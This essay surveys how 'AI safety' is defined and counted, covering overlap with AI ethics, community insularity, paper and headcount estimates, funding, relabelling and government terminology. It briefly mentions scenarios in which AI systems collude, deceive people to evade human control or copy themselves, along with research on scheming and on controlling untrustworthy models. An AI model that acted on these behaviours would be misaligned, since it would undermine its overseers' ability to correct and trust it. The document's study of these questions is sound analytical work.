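Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several problems that researchers in both fields study, often for different reasons. For example, both want to understand how models reach their decisions. Ethics researchers usually want explanations that help the people affected by a decision, such as someone refused a loan, while safety researchers more often want to help developers monitor and control the model. Researchers in both fields also complain about benchmarks that don't measure what they are supposed to, and about weak international coordination.

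They call the study of human values perhaps the most striking overlap. Safety researchers have developed methods for training a model on people's preferences, while ethics researchers have asked whose preferences those should be. Papers that bridge the fields often apply a safety method to an ethical question. The confrontational papers also discuss human values, but some express doubt that conflicting values can be combined into one target for a model.

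Engineering papers rarely engage with the other field. About 20% of the disengaged papers proposed ways to make systems more robust or resistant to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones did. Yet engineering work in one field can interfere with work in the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than training it to be only one of the two. An engineer who adds one safeguard may therefore make another harder to achieve, and would benefit from knowing this before the product is finished.

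Some problems that concern both safety and ethics researchers get little study. For example, only six of the 163 engaged papers discussed whether AI systems that are safe individually could cause harm together. Safety researchers worry that the systems might collude or fail to coordinate, and ethics researchers worry that many systems built from the same parts could have the same faults.

### How the safety community formed

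Studies of papers can't explain why the communities grew up apart. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined one of these communities in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism (roughly, the view that improving the far future is a major moral priority) and existential risk have merged into an "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy where Ahmed presented the research, they studied four activities: building a community through career advice and web forums, forecasting, publishing research, and running prize competitions.

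Their paper opens with an imaginary student whose path shows how these can fit together. She worries about the technology she is learning to build, so she joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She finds forums where people debate the future of humanity, takes a job at a company that makes language models, and spends evenings reading papers on those forums about how to make the models safer. She never needs to attend an ethics conference. She can also become convinced by forecasts that the problem is urgent, and can be drawn by a prize to a question that the community already considers important.

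None of this shows that her beliefs are wrong. People learn most fields from friends, teachers and employers, and they can hear true arguments on a forum. But it is a reason to check how many members reached their shared views independently. If a hundred people expect a catastrophe because they all read the same three authors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had reached that conclusion separately.

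*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) interprets the findings of Ahmed and her colleagues as a warning about intellectual monoculture. It emphasises that the community relies on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has a large influence on policy. As a remedy, it proposes a code of conduct requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. Outsiders could then test a claim without knowing the person who made it. This seems sensible, and it wouldn't require anyone to leave the community or give up a belief.

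Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately studied only one community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that equivalent research on AI ethics is largely lacking. AI ethics also has its own conferences, friendships and favourite authors, and until somebody studies them as closely, nobody can know which community is more inward-looking.

### A "trading zone"

The safety community includes universities, companies and nonprofits. Anna Thieser and other doctoral students in the social sciences mapped it in *What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 post that asked readers to check its data. They collected 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. To stop papers with long author lists from dominating the map, they gave each pair of co-authors on a paper with *n* authors a link of strength 1/√(*n* − 1). Each pair on a ten-author paper therefore gets a link one-third as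 strong as that between two people who write a paper alone.

Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network, though people in universities and people in companies form separate clusters within it. Authors who listed different employers on different papers play a large part in connecting the network. They are fewer than 10% of all authors but make up over 60% of the quarter who most often lie on the shortest paths between others. Most of them had changed jobs in mid-career, often between a university and a company.

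Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central because the companies' researchers collaborated less with outsiders. Thieser and her colleagues conclude that AI safety is less a unified field than a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while staying independent. For example, a company might provide access to a model, and a university a respected name. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, likewise describes AI safety as a "space between fields" and treats its ambiguities as useful rather than as signs of immaturity or deception.

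Commenters on the post questioned the sample. One pointed out that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole collection contains. Such programmes use mentors from other institutions, and their students may list their university as their affiliation, which could make universities look more central than they are. Another commenter noted that the collection reflects the priorities of a few forums and reading lists. Thieser replied that every hand-picked sample reflects the opinions of the people who pick it, and that the team had chosen co-authorship over citations because it is easier to interpret.

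The search method may also have made the field look more unified than it is. The team started from landmark papers and added more by searching for the work of prominent researchers. Such a search tends to find people who have worked with those already on the list and to miss isolated groups. The people with several employers may be central partly because they have written more papers, which gives them more chances to change jobs and gain co-authors. The distinction between companies and universities is probably sound, but the 95% figure doesn't deserve much confidence.

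### The distance from universities

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk came to work largely outside academia. (Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder is also a major funder of AI safety.) One reason is that academics didn't want these researchers. David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

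There were practical reasons too. Universities can't afford to train the most advanced models, and many researchers believe they need to work at a company to study them, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. People who expect human-level AI within two years may not want to wait that long. The reviews aren't always good either, since overworked reviewers increasingly give the job to ChatGPT.

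So the community built its own training programmes, funders and places to publish. Transformer credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with fast, detailed, good-faith discussion that is rare in journals. But researchers may not find out what others already know. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons people outside academia gave him for not publishing at such conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

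A more serious worry is that people who expect to find dangerous behaviour may find it too easily. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare current work on scheming with studies of ape language 50 years ago, in which scientists read too much into what the animals did. They note that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers that report such behaviour. They still take the risk seriously and argue that it deserves more careful experiments.

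Companies add a different bias to published research. A former OpenAI employee described a large group of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers mainly for how they would look. Another former OpenAI researcher said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If that is typical, outside review would sometimes make published research more alarming.

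Company and university researchers also differ in what they expect from AI. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about AI systems that could automate AI research. All the interviewees at leading companies said they regularly discussed the possibility at work. Academics described a sceptical culture, formed by decades of disappointed hopes for AI and by a review system that rewards criticism. One company researcher replied that sceptics had made similar arguments two and four years earlier and had been wrong. Both groups may be partly self-selected, because people who strongly believe in the technology often leave universities for companies.

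Not all of AI safety is insular in this way. Roytburg and Miller found nearly 3,000 pure safety papers at peer-reviewed conferences, and universities are central to Thieser's map, even if her sample exaggerates their role. The complaint fits the forums best. The large studies of papers leave forums out, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged of their earlier review, so there is the least data on the most insular part of the field.

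### Do separate communities have incompatible aims?

The researchers are best described as several overlapping communities. Specialists in safety and ethics mostly write papers within their own specialty, though a fair number work on both, and safety researchers are further divided by where they work. Separate communities can still have compatible aims. Firefighters and the officials who write building regulations rarely produce reports together, yet both want fewer people to die in fires. Co-authors need to know each other and share a method, and an ethicist who interviews defendants has little use for an engineer's experiments on reward hacking, even if each admires the other's work.

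Interviews support the less pessimistic interpretation. The experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* said the barrier was limited access to knowledge and people, not disagreement about what matters. One said it was hard to connect experts in human-centred AI with the people who wanted to learn from them. People who agree to an interview on this subject may well be friendlier to the other side than most, so the finding may not hold for everyone.

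A meeting place would help with access, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) now holds a conference for both fields. Interviewees liked it but felt it leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence". Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study there, note that even its call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks. *Studying People to Study AI* also warns that forcing the fields together could produce "human-washing", in which a safety team adds a few human participants to a study to make the work look more credible.

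Some obstacles are disagreements, though, and Roytburg and Miller identify one complaint from each side. Ethics researchers object that work on existential risk takes attention and money from people who are suffering now. Engineers object that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a model. The second complaint can be at least partly resolved, because engineers can test some ethical demands, such as Varshney and Alemzadeh's limit on the extra risk to a protected group.

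Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, raise a conflict that is harder to resolve. Safety researchers tend to worry that criminals will remove the safeguards, while ethics researchers tend to worry that a few companies will control the technology and decide who can afford it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat this as a central disagreement over how much centralised control of AI is justified. Joint research could show how easily people can remove the safeguards, or how much a closed model costs a hospital in a poor country. The two groups might accept these results and still disagree about whether the developer should release the model.

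## How do definitions change the field's size and funding?

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or 7,500 a year. The two figures use different definitions of the field, and McAleese's 400 people would each have had to write about 19 articles a year alone to match ETO's count. McAleese counted staff at organisations that work on very advanced AI, while ETO counted research on almost any way an AI system can go wrong in use.

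### Counting papers

ETO counts an article as AI safety research if it is mainly about getting AI systems to do their intended jobs in the real world "with minimal adverse side effects". This covers robustness, explainability, alignment, monitoring and unwanted bias. Where developers haven't stated their intentions, ETO assumes they don't want their systems to do anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring program that illegally discriminates is therefore failing at its intended job, and research on fixing it counts as safety research.

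ETO calls the definition "broad by design", but it leaves out some work that people worried about catastrophe consider central. An article about how AI might eventually destabilise certain governments wouldn't count, because the effect is too indirect. Research on public policy is less likely to count than engineering research. The definition also excludes philosophical arguments about what fairness means and most work on privacy.

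To apply the definition, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not. They then wrote 83 rules, mostly based on keywords or dates, and used them to train a program to sort the rest of the literature. ETO's *Documentation* reports that two people independently applied the definition to 256 of the articles and agreed on 75% of them.

In tests, staff agreed with 73.1% of the program's safety labels, and the program found 79.8% of the articles that staff considered to be about safety. If the same rates held everywhere, about 33,000 of the 45,000 articles it labelled as safety would be correct, and adding the ones it missed would bring the total to about 41,000. However, some of the test articles came from conferences where safety is a common subject. Safety is much rarer among ordinary AI articles, so false alarms probably make up a larger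 share of what the program finds there.

ETO estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research from 2018 to 2023. The share looks a little higher in newer data. ETO's Research Almanac lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The same calculation for all AI research gives about 1.84 million articles, so safety's share is about 3%. Safety makes up about 4.5% of American AI research and 1.5% of Chinese AI research, though both figures omit articles published only in Chinese.

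Academic reviews have produced much smaller totals. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which uses another definition, found 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability" among 9,439 on generative AI from selected companies and universities. The table compares it with ETO's count and the reviews by Roytburg and Miller, Silva and Oduro, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh.

| Count | What it includes | Safety papers | Share of the papers searched | ETO's total divided by this one |
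|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Almost any failure of an AI system in use | 45,000 | About 2% | 1 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Conference papers that matched safety keywords but no ethics keywords | 2,874 | 2.8% | 16 |
| Silva and Oduro | Conference papers on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 2,182 | 3.1% | 21 |
| *Real-World Gaps* | Safety and reliability of generative AI | 1,178 | 12.5% | 38 |
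| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Mostly peer-reviewed papers, chosen by hand | 383 | Not comparable | 117 |

The definitions account for only part of this difference. ETO found 21 times as many safety papers as Silva and Oduro, but it also searched roughly 30 times as many papers. The shares in the first three rows are similar even though the definitions differ. ETO applied a broad definition to a huge collection that includes AI for farming and medicine, where few authors write about safety. Silva and Oduro applied a narrow definition to papers from ten leading conferences, and the differences in definition and collection happen to offset each other.

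Silva and Oduro sorted all 69,290 of their papers by topic, which makes it possible to isolate the effect of the definition by applying different definitions to the same papers.

| What counts as AI safety | Papers | Share of all 69,290 |
|---|---|---|
| Only control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 0.04% |
| Silva and Oduro's definition | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Everything they classed as safety or ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |

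The last total is 229 times the first only because the definition changed. Neither total exactly fits the view it most resembles. Someone who cares only about catastrophe would add to the first total at least some of the 761 papers on interpretability and the 113 on supervising systems that are hard to check. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want to include all work against harm, would probably leave out many of the 313 papers on philosophical foundations, but they would add research on the reliability of ordinary models, which Silva and Oduro put in a separate class.

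The field's measured size also depends on a smaller choice, how central safety must be for a paper to count. Silva and Oduro's first pass found 3,172 safety papers, but their second pass dropped 990 of them, nearly a third, because safety was only a minor topic. When they gave a sample of safety and ethics papers to a different language model, it made the same decision about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46 because most of the papers passed.

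### Counting people

McAleese estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. He found organisations with an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety.

His list extends beyond people who worry about extinction. It includes 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are known mainly for work on AI's present effects on society. It also includes 50 at the European AI Office and 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. A member of the Leverhulme Centre commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most advanced AI. Apart Research, a training organisation, appears twice, once with 10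 people and once with 40.

Removing all of these doubtful cases makes little difference. The two tables add up to 1,109 people, excluding organisations that have closed. About 1,000 remain after removing the two institutes, the European office, three-quarters of the Cambridge centre and the smaller entry for Apart.

One commenter, who does technical safety research at a university, expected the people missing from McAleese's list to outweigh any overcounting. The list covered people at AI safety organisations, but many academics do similar work without calling it AI safety or belonging to such an organisation. McAleese agreed that he was using the organisations as a stand-in for the field. The 200 papers in Thieser's map of AI safety have 1,815 authors, more than McAleese's whole estimate, although many of them will have worked on safety only briefly.

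The estimate is also getting old. McAleese lists ten people at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, disclosed a two-year grant to Redwood of more than $70 million. For ten people, that would be more than $3.5 million each per year. Redwood may spend much of the money on computing, but it has presumably grown or plans to.

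### Which claims of neglect survive?

People often use such numbers to argue that the world neglects AI safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported an earlier version of ETO's 2% figure and said the figure raised questions about the priorities of governments and companies. It also reported that from 2017 to 2021, safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors and 1% of those by Chinese authors.

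Safety is a small part of AI research under every definition here, provided that "AI research" means the whole subject. Even safety and ethics together make up less than a tenth of the conference papers. But the percentage also depends on the denominator. In *Real-World Gaps*, one in eight papers on generative AI concerned safety or reliability. That figure is more relevant to whether the makers of chatbots neglect safety, because the denominator of ETO's 2% includes work that uses AI to identify crop diseases.

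The claim that only about 1,100 people work on AI safety depends much more on the definition. It is roughly true if we count only people at organisations that work on very advanced AI. It is plainly false under ETO's definition, because so few people couldn't have written 56,000 articles in six years.

If a broad definition gives a small number, a narrower one usually gives an even smaller number. If all technical safety research is 2% of AI research, then technical research on preventing catastrophe must be less than 2%. But a small number under a narrow definition doesn't imply a small number under a broad one, so a campaigner can't use McAleese's count of 1,100 people to show that the world neglects biased software or unreliable medical programs. The inference from broad to narrow also fails for policy work, because ETO's definition tends to leave that work out. Most of McAleese's 500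 non-technical workers therefore add little to ETO's total.

Silva and Oduro's 28 papers also support the claim that the most alarming scenarios get very little attention at the main conferences, though much of the research on those scenarios appears in company reports and on web forums.

Every count shows growth, but at very different rates. ETO found that annual output roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. McAleese estimates that the number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year, which would multiply it by 2.6 in five years. At the conferences Silva and Oduro studied, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase. A funder deciding whether the field is growing fast enough could therefore be encouraged or worried, depending on which count they use.

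How much research is needed depends on how likely the harms are and how hard they are to prevent, and none of these counts measure that.

### Counting money

Manifund, itself a funder, tracks grants in the field in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) and says that many of the figures are best guesses. Its estimates for the main funders add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are somewhat too high because funders sometimes give to each other, so some money is counted twice.

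Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total. It was called Open Philanthropy until that year, when, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, its giving to all causes rose by more than 50%. Even for this one funder, there are three plausible answers to how much it gave to AI safety in 2025:

- Its Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists $324 million in grants.
- Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and supporting new organisations.
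- Manifund adds the first fund to another for global catastrophic risks in general, and gets $409 million.

The highest figure is 26% above the lowest, though all three are for the same funder and year. The 2026 estimate is even less certain. Coefficient has said it is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks, and Manifund uses this as its estimate for AI safety. But catastrophic risks include pandemics, and Coefficient also works on biosecurity. By mid-October, Coefficient's public database showed about $287 million for 2026 in the two funds, although it was missing at least one grant of $160 million.

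The totals also depend on what counts as funding. They leave out the salaries AI companies pay their own safety staff. They also leave out NVIDIA's promise of computing power for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which the company values at $250 million over five years. But they include money for things many people wouldn't call safety research. For example, Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making platform, is expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, $275,000 of which will go to Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events.

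A broad definition of AI safety would include research on fairness, privacy and accountability, but the bulletin mostly doesn't track grants for that work. The $566 million is therefore an estimate for one community's funders, not for worldwide spending on making AI less harmful.

### How funders describe what they pay for

Funders use surprisingly varied names for this work. The table shows six programmes, using the most recent calls or descriptions from 2026.

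| Funder | What the programme covers | Money | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Catastrophic risks from AI | $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Its call for new organisations rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI Foundation | "AI resilience": biological and cyber defence, the safety of models, and effects on young people | About $250 million expected in 2026 | No way to apply; economic effects belong to a separate programme |
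| Schmidt Sciences | Trustworthy AI, interpretability, and safety among many AI agents | $10 million in 2025, about $20 million expected in 2026 | Mostly academic research; no unsolicited proposals |
| UK AI Security Institute | Alignment | More than £27 million, pooled from several backers | Alignment alone, to judge by the name "Alignment Project" |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Narrow projects on urgent problems | More than $10 million since 2023 | No new grants announced in 2026 |
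| AI Forge (US government) | Interpretability, control, robustness and assurance | About $1.5 million per award for one year | American universities only |

Coefficient's wording covers the narrowest range of harms. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. Funding ranges from $200,000 for a new idea to more than $200 million for a large organisation. Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that have nothing to do with catastrophic risks from AI. A proposal to audit biased sentencing tools would probably fail this filter, however good it was. Besides the grant to Redwood, Coefficient's recent awards include $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

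The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has a much wider programme under the heading "resilience", which can cover both defences against engineered viruses and the effects of chatbots on teenagers. In June 2026 the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for this programme, but by 1 November it hadn't published a list of recipients. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether most of the money is going to problems that Coefficient would also fund.

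Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has renamed its "AI Safety Science" programme "Science of Trustworthy AI". It funded 27 projects in 2025. In 2026 it made three calls for proposals, including a joint call with Google DeepMind and others, worth up to $10 million, on what happens when many AI agents interact. No winners had been announced for any of the three by November.

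The British institute, which has replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, runs a fund named after alignment. The fund's backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Of the six, only the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, still uses "AI safety" in the name of its fund, which appears to be winding down.

AI Forge, a joint programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took proposals until early November. It covers technical subjects that researchers can study without holding any view about extinction. The NSF had used similar language in 2023 for an earlier programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, when it called for systems that researchers could show with high confidence to be safe, including in unforeseen conditions. Open Philanthropy, whose interest in AI came largely from its concern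 about catastrophe, provided part of the money for that programme, but an engineer who worked on drones could have applied without considering a machine takeover.

### Relabelling

When funding becomes available for work under a particular name, researchers have a reason to use that name for what they were already doing. This isn't necessarily dishonest, because a broad definition may cover their work. But if it happens often, the field's spending and paper counts can rise quickly while the research changes little.

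The usual precedent is nanotechnology. K. Eric Drexler popularized the word in the 1980s for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. In 2000 the American government announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which defined the subject mainly by size, roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Chemists who already studied particles that small could now call their work nanotechnology without changing it. Most of the initiative's money went to chemistry, materials and electronics, and very little went to Drexler's machines.

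People who fear extinction from AI have reason to worry about an outcome similar to nanotechnology's, though the two fields differ in who controls the money. A government agency gave nanotechnology a definition that thousands of chemists already met. Coefficient, which provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, asks applicants to address catastrophic risk and filters out those who don't. Researchers can more easily describe old work as research on "robustness and assurance" than as relevant to catastrophe, so relabelling is more likely in programmes like AI Forge.

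Relabelling could explain the growth in safety papers, but there are other possible explanations. The number in Silva and Oduro's conferences more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 had given thousands of researchers a chatbot to attack, explain and retrain, and many of the new papers are about that work. Coefficient's spending on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding also more than doubled, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. The 2025 money can't have caused the increase in papers between 2023 and 2024, although researchers may have responded to earlier grants or to the hope of future ones.

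The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and they stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers. They should have become scarcer if many ethics researchers had started calling their work safety. Their share at the general conferences did fall to 4.2% by 2025, which hints that some of them did. But a language model sorted the papers by topic, so a new label wouldn't necessarily have changed how it classified them.

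Silva and Oduro also found that safety became more central to the safety papers as the field grew. That seems to count against relabelling, since someone who just wants to use a fashionable word might mention it only in passing. However, they judged how central safety was from titles and abstracts, where a researcher seeking a safety grant would take most care to emphasise it.

Relabelling is probably most common in research on robustness. A researcher who altered photographs to fool image classifiers in 2019 might now write prompts that fool chatbots and call this work AI safety. Her skills and even her mathematics may be much the same, but more than the label has changed, because she studies a different system that could do different damage.

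Work can also stop being labeled as safety research. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a search for preprints on this method found 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. The post attributes the increase to the method becoming standard practice rather than a safety topic. Those preprints would outnumber all the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found at ten conferences in 2025. An analyst who leaves them out may conclude that safety research is scarce, partly because a method that came out of it is now widely used.

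### Does the wording move the money?

A funder's grants usually match its definition, but that doesn't mean the definition caused the grants. Coefficient's founders and staff were already worried about catastrophe when they wrote their calls for proposals, and wrote them accordingly. If they replaced "AI safety" with another phrase, they would probably fund much the same people. The name of their main AI fund already leaves out the word "safety".

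Funders who use different words often support the same organisations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that the research group's principal supporters in 2025 included Coefficient, which speaks of catastrophic risks; Schmidt Sciences, which now speaks of trustworthy AI; and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. If wording strongly determined where money went, funders with such different vocabularies would be less likely to choose the same group. But this is one example, and FAR.AI may be unusually good at describing its work in several ways.

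The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly supports work on existential risk, divided its main 2026 grant round into three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. It expected to distribute between $2 million and $4 million in the Freedom track but recommended $31.2 million, more than twice as much as in the Main track. The planned budget for the Freedom track therefore didn't limit what funders spent under that label. A second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, joined the round and contributed $29 million across the tracks, so the extra money may reflect his and the evaluators' preferences. The word "freedom" may also have attracted stronger applications, and the totals don't show how much each of these mattered.

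A definition's wording probably has more influence when the people applying it did not choose the funding priority. A donor who decides on every grant himself can ignore his own definition. An outside reviewer for the NSF has only the text of the call to go by, and will score an excellent proposal about drones highly if the text allows it. Some of Open Philanthropy's money for preventing catastrophe could have gone to ordinary engineering this way. An automatic filter is even stricter, because a person may never read the proposals it rejects.

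Schmidt Sciences has renamed its programme, which could provide better evidence. Once it announces its 2026 winners, somebody could compare them with the 27 projects from 2025. If many more of the new winners had never used the word "safety", that would suggest the new name had an effect. The comparison would still be weak, because the head of the programme left in July and the 2026 calls covered different subjects.

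An analyst could test for relabelling by following individual researchers before and after they received a safety grant. If their methods, data and problems stayed the same while "safety" began to appear in their abstracts, the grant had changed little besides how they described their work. The analyst would also need to follow applicants who narrowly missed a grant, since they might have adopted the word at the same time because it was becoming popular.

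An experiment would be the most convincing test of whether a word changes funding decisions. A funder could take a hundred real proposals on, say, detecting when a model is wrong, and prepare two versions of each, identical except that one calls the work "AI safety" and the other calls it "AI reliability". It would then send each reviewer one version at random and compare the scores. If one label consistently scored higher, that would show that the wording affects which projects get money. A different study would be needed to show whether it affects how much donors give.

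## What do governments mean by AI safety, and why did some switch to "security"?

American and British officials have used "AI safety" for problems ranging from faulty hospital software to machines that escape human control. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the names of the institutes they had set up to study it. When a government changes its vocabulary, the new words can end up in laws and in instructions to officials, where they affect which harms a law covers and which models officials test.

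### Three American texts

The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) offered Americans five protections. It lists protection from "unsafe or ineffective systems" separately from protection against discrimination by algorithms, but its safety chapter, *Safe and Effective Systems*, gives examples of both. One is a sepsis-prediction program, used by hundreds of hospitals, that performed worse than its designer claimed and tired staff with false alarms. Another is moderation software that silenced Black people who quoted racist messages to criticise them. A third is cameras in delivery vans that cost drivers their bonuses by blaming them when other cars cut them off, though few safety engineers would call a lost bonus a safety failure.

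California's *SB 1047*, a bill with "Safe and Secure Innovation" in its title, had a much narrower aim and would not have covered the sepsis program. It would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage.

The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and a narrower one, *California SB 53*, followed in 2025. Its title has "Transparency" where the earlier bill's had "Safe and Secure". It defines a "catastrophic risk" partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, which is far short of extinction. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators amended SB 53 so that some kinds of "critical safety incident" count only if they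 cause harm, which excludes some near misses.

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, had the broadest scope. Its title called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and the first of its eight principles was that AI "must be safe and secure". The order seems to have treated discrimination as partly a safety problem. Civil rights had a separate principle, as did workers' interests, consumer protection and privacy. But the first principle also required systems to comply with federal law, which forbids many kinds of discrimination, and the order's definition of red-teaming included a search for discriminatory outputs.

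The order also recognized loss of control as a risk. It defined a class of powerful "dual-use" models by three examples of what they might do: help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

### Safety as a "boundary object"

In *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), Victor Zhenyi Wang argued that the Blueprint and SB 1047 define safety in fundamentally different ways. A model could be safe under the bill but fail the Blueprint's standard, as the sepsis program shows. Wang also thought a model could follow the Blueprint and still cause a critical harm. This is less clear, because developers following the Blueprint would look for risks from "purposeful misuse" as well as from ordinary use. One of the Blueprint's examples is a device made for finding lost property, which stalkers used to follow people.

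Wang's main idea is that "AI safety" works as a *boundary object*, something that different groups can share without agreeing on exactly what it means. The term "boundary object" comes from a 1989 study of a natural history museum, where amateur collectors and professional biologists could work with the same specimens for different reasons. Similarly, a civil rights lawyer and a specialist in biological weapons can both support a policy on "AI safety" without first having to persuade each other.

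A vague word lets communities with different ideas of safety work together. Wang's example is Executive Order 14110, which he reads as the work of several such communities. A vague word also leaves room for argument. Around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake pictures: "is that not existential for her?" Wang takes her to be asking whose safety the summit was about, a question that a fixed definition might have ruled out.

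The drawback is that people who share a word can overlook a trade-off. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are mostly about competition, Wang says, but they can also look like a safety measure because they limit who can build the most powerful systems. Someone who fears extinction may therefore support them without asking whether a worse rivalry with China would make a catastrophe more likely.

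The institute that Britain announced a few days after the executive order is better evidence for the benefit of a shared term than the order itself, because people with very different fears could all find their own problem in the institute's plans. The order's drafters gave most of the communities a principle of their own, so the cooperation may have come from listing separate concerns rather than from sharing a term.

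### Britain's AI Safety Institute

A government statement quoted in Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* promised that the new body would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the science and technology ministry planned tests in four areas:

- abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, such as knowledge of chemistry or hacking;
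- effects on society, including manipulation, biased outputs and "systemic discrimination";
- how well a system's safeguards and cybersecurity work;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving people or making copies of itself.

The ministry added that "Both AI safety and security are in scope."

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth,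 said that its focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later, in a statement to UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

These statements are consistent only if the institute had never focused on bias, but the 2023 plan included bias in one of its four areas. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, adds that the institute had invited grant applications on AI that manipulates public opinion or reinforces social biases in transport and emergency services. Kyle's claim was wrong about what the government had asked the institute to do. It may have been more accurate about how most of the staff spent their time. Counting the institute's publications on bias before and after the announcement would be a good way to check.

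The reference to freedom of speech is odder, because the government was promising not to work on something that none of the four areas had included.

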